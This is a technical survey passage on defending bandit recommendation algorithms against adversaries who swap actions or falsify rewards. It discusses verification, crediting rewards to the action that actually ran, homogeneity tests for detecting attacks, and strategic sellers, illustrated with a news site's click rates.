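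An adversary who swaps actions can't reproduce the attack with only the two tied restaurants, because swapping them leaves the mean reward unchanged. With a third, worse restaurant, the adversary can show that one whenever the learner picks the restaurant the adversary wants to suppress. An adversary willing to keep interfering can more simply show restaurant B every time the learner picks restaurant A for one of these readers. The learner's records still match the true mean rewards and neither kind of true regret rises, but none of those readers ever sees restaurant A.

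## Verifying rewards and recording which action was executed

A log of the page each reader saw would reveal the swap of restaurant A for restaurant B in the first round. The learners discussed so far have no such log, and most of their guarantees hold only if the attacks are limited. Other defences also show the learner either the true rewards in selected rounds or the action that was executed.

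### Buying true rewards

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies a bandit without contexts whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The adversary sees the chosen action and its reward, and can change the reward to any other value in that range. In any round, the learner can pay to get the true reward through a secure channel or an audit.

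A number of verifications of order log T is enough to restore logarithmic regret, however much the adversary falsifies. The simplest algorithm that achieves this, Secure-ETC ("explore then commit"), verifies every reward until it has identified the best action with an error probability of at most 1/T. It then picks that action for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so falsifying them has no effect. If $\Delta_a$ is the gap between action a and the best action, then

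$$\text{expected regret} \sim \sum_{a \neq \text{best}} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}, \qquad \text{expected verifications} \sim \sum_{a \neq \text{best}} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_a^2} .$$

For click rates of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 and a million readers, this comes to about 500 lost clicks and 11,000 verified rounds, ignoring constant factors. With small probability, Secure-ETC never stops exploring. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, avoids this by building verification into UCB, and its regret and number of verifications are of the same order. Rangi and colleagues also prove that logarithmic regret requires on the order of log T verifications.

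These amounts depend on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know in advance. If it can verify only B rewards and the adversary can falsify everything else, every learner has regret of at least order $T\sqrt{K/B}$ on some problems. This is because a learner with B verified rewards can't reliably detect gaps much smaller than $\sqrt{K/B}$, so it can lose about that much per round in a constant fraction of the T rounds. Restoring the usual worst-case regret of $\sqrt{KT}$ would take a number of verifications proportional to T. If one verification counts the same as one lost click, the total of verifications and lost clicks is at least order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million readers.

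The same paper's Secure-BARBAR covers the case where both sides have a limit. It verifies the first B/K picks of each action and keeps the resulting averages for reference. Later it relies on unverified rewards, but if their average strays too far from the verified one, it uses the nearest value within the allowed distance. Leaving out K and logarithms, its regret is of order

$$\min\{C,\ T/\sqrt B\},$$

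plus the usual logarithmic term. With 10,000 verifications in a million rounds, corruption beyond C = 10,000 does no further damage. However, the theorem assumes a weak adversary, who commits before seeing the chosen action. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar bound for a strong adversary if the learner knows C, and leave the case of unknown C open.

*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) extends verification to a team of learners working on the same problem. About $K\log(\cdot)/\Delta^2$ verified rewards are enough for the whole team, even if the corruption is proportional to the total number of picks and the adversary knows which rounds the team verifies. The learners send each other recommended actions with confidence intervals computed only from verified rewards. If they instead shared raw rewards and each added them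 to its own estimates, one falsified reward would mislead every learner.

### What a verified reward has to certify

An audit of the click log would not catch a swapped action, because the log correctly records whether the reader clicked. In Rangi and colleagues' model, a verified reward is the true reward of the chosen action, so the audit would have to confirm that the chosen action ran and produced the reward. To verify a round, a site would probably have to deliver the page itself, bypassing the suspect server.

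Learning about a swap afterwards is less useful, because if the adversary replaces sports in every audited round, the learner finds out that those rewards are worthless but never gets a true reward for sports. Rangi and colleagues leave it to future work to study verification that tells the learner only whether a reward is genuine.

Verification also protects the site less against an adversary who swaps actions than against one who falsifies rewards. A reward attack changes only the report of a click that the site has already earned or missed, so once Secure-ETC commits to sports, the site earns what sports earns. An adversary who swaps actions can keep showing gardening after the learner commits. The learner's chosen actions then have logarithmic regret, but the site still loses 0.08 clicks in every attacked round.

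### Crediting the action that ran

Now suppose the learner can't ensure that its chosen action runs, but gets a trustworthy record of the executed action $e_t$ after each round. Standard algorithms don't use such a record. Thompson sampling, for example, treats the chosen action as the executed one, as Stirn and Jebara (2018) point out in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*. To use the record, UCB only needs to credit each reward to the executed action.

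Let $n_a$ be the number of rounds in which action a has run so far, $\bar r_a$ its average reward in those rounds, and

$$w(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{4\log n + 2\log\big(\pi^2 K/(3\delta)\big)}{n}} .$$

If any action has never been executed, the modified UCB tries it. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest score $\bar r_a + w(n_a)$. Its regret bound follows in four steps.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average $\bar r_a$ stays within $w(n_a)$ of the true mean. Liu and Lai use this fact for their adversary, who keeps its averages by executed action. The adversary decides which action runs before the reward exists, so it can't bias the average.
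2. If the learner picks an inferior action a, the score of a is at least the best action's score, which is at least the best action's true mean. The score of a is also at most its own true mean plus $2w(n_a)$. Hence $\Delta_a \le 2w(n_a)$.
3. Whenever the learner picks a and a runs, $n_a$ goes up by one. This can happen at most $m_a + 1$ times, where $m_a$ is the largest n for which $2w(n) \ge \Delta_a$.
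4. In an attacked round, the executed action falls short of the best by at most D, the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards.

Adding up the two kinds of rounds gives

$$R^{\text{exec}}_T \;\le\; \sum_{a \neq \text{best}} (m_a + 1)\,\Delta_a \;+\; A D .$$

The sum is the bound without an attack, and each attacked round adds at most D. The same total bound applies to the true regret of the chosen actions. The learner doesn't need to know A.

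The attack that needed only a few swaps no longer works because a blocked action keeps its score. If the adversary shows gardening whenever the learner picks sports, the learner records the poor rewards under gardening. Sports keeps its high optimistic score, so the learner picks it again in the next round, and the adversary has to make another swap. Under ordinary UCB, the same swaps would lower the average for sports until the learner stopped picking it.

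For the click rates above, with σ = ½ and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,900 + 0.08A clicks for any horizon. A learner that always shows politics loses 0.04 clicks per reader, or four million over a hundred million readers. The adversary would need almost 50 million swaps to cause that loss against the modified UCB. Liu and Lai's bound for ordinary UCB, on the same site and horizon, was about 523,000 swaps.

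LinUCB can use the record in the same way, by adding the context and reward to the executed action's matrix and vector. The elliptic potential lemma still applies to the rounds without a swap, and the swapped rounds only add correct data. The regret of the executed actions is therefore at most LinUCB's usual bound plus A times the largest difference in mean reward between two actions in any context.

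### What the record can't prevent

An adversary who can attack every round still wins, because it can show gardening to everyone. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, calculate the best a learner can do if an adversary takes over with probability ρ in each step. When there is only one step, the value is

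$$(1-\rho)\max_a \mu_a + \rho \min_a \mu_a ,$$

so even a learner that knows all the mean rewards loses ρD per round. With ρT attacked rounds on average, the total is the same AD as in the bound above.

Against an adversary with unlimited swaps, recording the executed action can leave the site worse off. If the adversary shows gardening whenever the learner picks sports, and otherwise does nothing, the modified UCB keeps picking sports and gets about 0.02 clicks per reader. A captured learner switches to politics and gets 0.06. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that, in general, what a learner converges to depends on whether its update uses the chosen or the executed action.

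The first step of the proof also fails if the adversary knows more about the readers than the learner does. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) studies learners whose recommendations people sometimes override, such as an app that suggests treatments to stroke patients. It shows that crediting rewards to the executed action can lead to linear regret. In one example, healthy, rich patients always take a mildly harmful treatment, while poorer and less healthy patients take it only if told to. The treatment then looks beneficial because the patients who take it are disproportionately healthy and rich.

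An adversary can create this kind of bias deliberately. Suppose half the readers are keen and half are casual, and only the adversary can tell which is which.

| | Keen readers | Casual readers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 |

When the learner picks sports, the adversary shows politics to keen readers and leaves casual readers alone. The record of executed actions is accurate, but the data for sports now come only from casual readers, with a click rate of 0.04, while politics averages at least 0.06. The learner settles on politics, and the attack again succeeds with few interventions, because the adversary has to intervene only when the learner occasionally retries sports. This attack can be ruled out only if the learner's context includes everything about the reader that the adversary can use.

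When the overrides are not hostile, a record can be useful despite this bias. Della Penna and colleagues run three bandits. One credits the chosen action, one credits the executed action, and one learns only from rounds where the two agree. A fourth bandit learns which of the three to follow. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, one version of this hybrid led to 9.2 more survivals than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored the record. But the hybrid's regret guarantee takes the overrides as given, so it doesn't rule out capture by an adversary.

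The record matters much less when commands are lost at random. Karakas, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?*, consider a drone that misses each command with probability ε and then repeats the last action it received. The best worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + K/(1-\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors, whether or not the learner knows which action ran. Without a record, the learner can repeat each command until it has almost certainly arrived, but this fails against an adversary who can block the same command every time.

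All of this assumes that the adversary can't forge the record. An insider who controls both the delivery server and its log can show a gardening article and log it as "sports", so the learner still credits sports with the reader's response to gardening. The record would have to come from a source the insider doesn't control, perhaps the reader's browser.

### Looking for signs of an attack

A site that has neither verified rewards nor a record can still check its data for suspicious patterns. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a homogeneity test, which checks whether an action's recorded rewards could all have come from one distribution. After each round, the learner computes an interval that extends w(n), the same function as above, on either side of the action's current average. If the mean has never changed, all these intervals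 should contain it. The learner raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for some action have no point in common. If nobody attacks, the probability of an alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

The test works well against attacks that push an action's rewards down after a few unaltered ones. In simulations with ten and thirty actions, it caught Jun and colleagues' reward attack on UCB with high probability. For UCB, the paper proves that an undetected attack will almost certainly fail if the first reward exceeds the target's true mean by more than w(1). Otherwise, an attack exists that usually succeeds and triggers the alarm with probability at most δ. With three articles and δ = 0.05, w(1) is about 1.6 for clicks. A click counts as at most 1, so the first reward can never exceed the mean by that much, and the first result never protects the site.

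The test would probably miss a substitution that stays constant from the first round. If the adversary shows gardening every time the learner picks sports, all the rewards in the file for sports come from gardening, and their averages settle around 0.02 just as honest averages would. Similarly, the proof that the stealthy attack escapes detection relies on the fact that lowering every reward of an action by the same amount from the first pick doesn't change the differences between the averages. The mixture in Proposition 1 is also fixed from the start, so on a click site it escapes the test too.

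An adversary who has to learn the rewards is easier to detect, because its early swaps vary. Liu and Lai's attack on UCB leaves the first K rounds alone and then tries several replacement actions, so the average for sports drifts downwards. But clicks are so noisy that the test can distinguish two averages 0.04 apart only when each is based on more than 7,000 rewards. There appears to be no published test of either kind of substitution. The 2024 paper applies its method only to altered rewards and mentions action replacement as related work. Zeng and colleagues leave anomaly detection and audits of individual actions to future research.

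Detection is much easier if the site knows what honest data look like. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an adversary who starts changing actions at an unknown time, when the victim knows how the system behaves without an attack. The detection delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the information each observation gives about the attack. Suppose a site knows that sports gets 0.10 clicks per view, and accepts one false alarm per million views. If the adversary starts showing gardening instead, the site should notice after about 270 picks of sports. The adversary can delay detection by swapping less often, but it then does less damage.

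A new site has no attack-free period to compare with, since the learner is still estimating the click rates. Verified rounds, in which the site delivers the page itself, could provide the comparison. If sports gets a click rate of 0.10 in verified rounds and 0.02 in the rest, something is wrong with the delivery, even if the substitution has been constant from the beginning.

### Sellers who want to be picked

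Some manipulators care only about their own traffic, and a learner can use that against them. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) treats each action as a seller who sees the true context for its product and can report a false one. Their lies don't affect the rewards, because exaggerating a product's relevance doesn't make customers like it more. The paper doesn't limit how much sellers may lie, but it assumes that they respond to the algorithm in Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller could get more picks by changing its own strategy alone. It also assumes that sellers never make themselves look worse than they are, and that the gap between the best action and the others doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

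Under these assumptions, LinUCB has linear regret whenever picking at random would, because every seller exaggerates and they all look about equally good. The paper's alternative, the Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism, keeps a separate estimate for each seller. It permanently drops a seller if the total of its cautious predictions of reward, based on the seller's reports, exceeds a generous estimate of what the seller has delivered. The mechanism's regret is of order $dK^2\sqrt{KT}$ in every equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors. When the other sellers are honest, no seller can gain more than about $d\sqrt{KT}$ picks by lying.

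In a simulation, five sellers adjusted their reports over 20 periods of 10,000 rounds each. LinUCB did better than the mechanism at first, when every seller was truthful. By the end, LinUCB was almost as bad as picking at random, while the mechanism's regret had hardly changed.

The threat of being dropped works only on sellers who want to stay on the site and who act independently. Someone who wants to harm the site has no reason to fear it. Sellers can also cooperate. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed and Calauzènes, 2024) studies agents who each control an action, can misreport its rewards and can communicate with each other, and finds equilibria that leave a low-regret learner with linear regret. *COBRA* (2025) offers another contextual bandit algorithm with sublinear regret that is designed to make honesty the best strategy, but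 it too relies on incentives.

An adversary who replaces actions can get an honest seller dropped. In a simpler version of the mechanism, the learner already knows how contexts translate into rewards and drops a seller whose promised total exceeds the delivered total by more than $2\sqrt{n\log T}$ after $n$ picks. Suppose sports truthfully promises 0.10 clicks per view, but each time the learner picks it, a rival shows gardening instead, which delivers 0.02. With $T$ at one million rounds, the mechanism permanently drops sports after about 8,600 swaps, and the rival can then stop.
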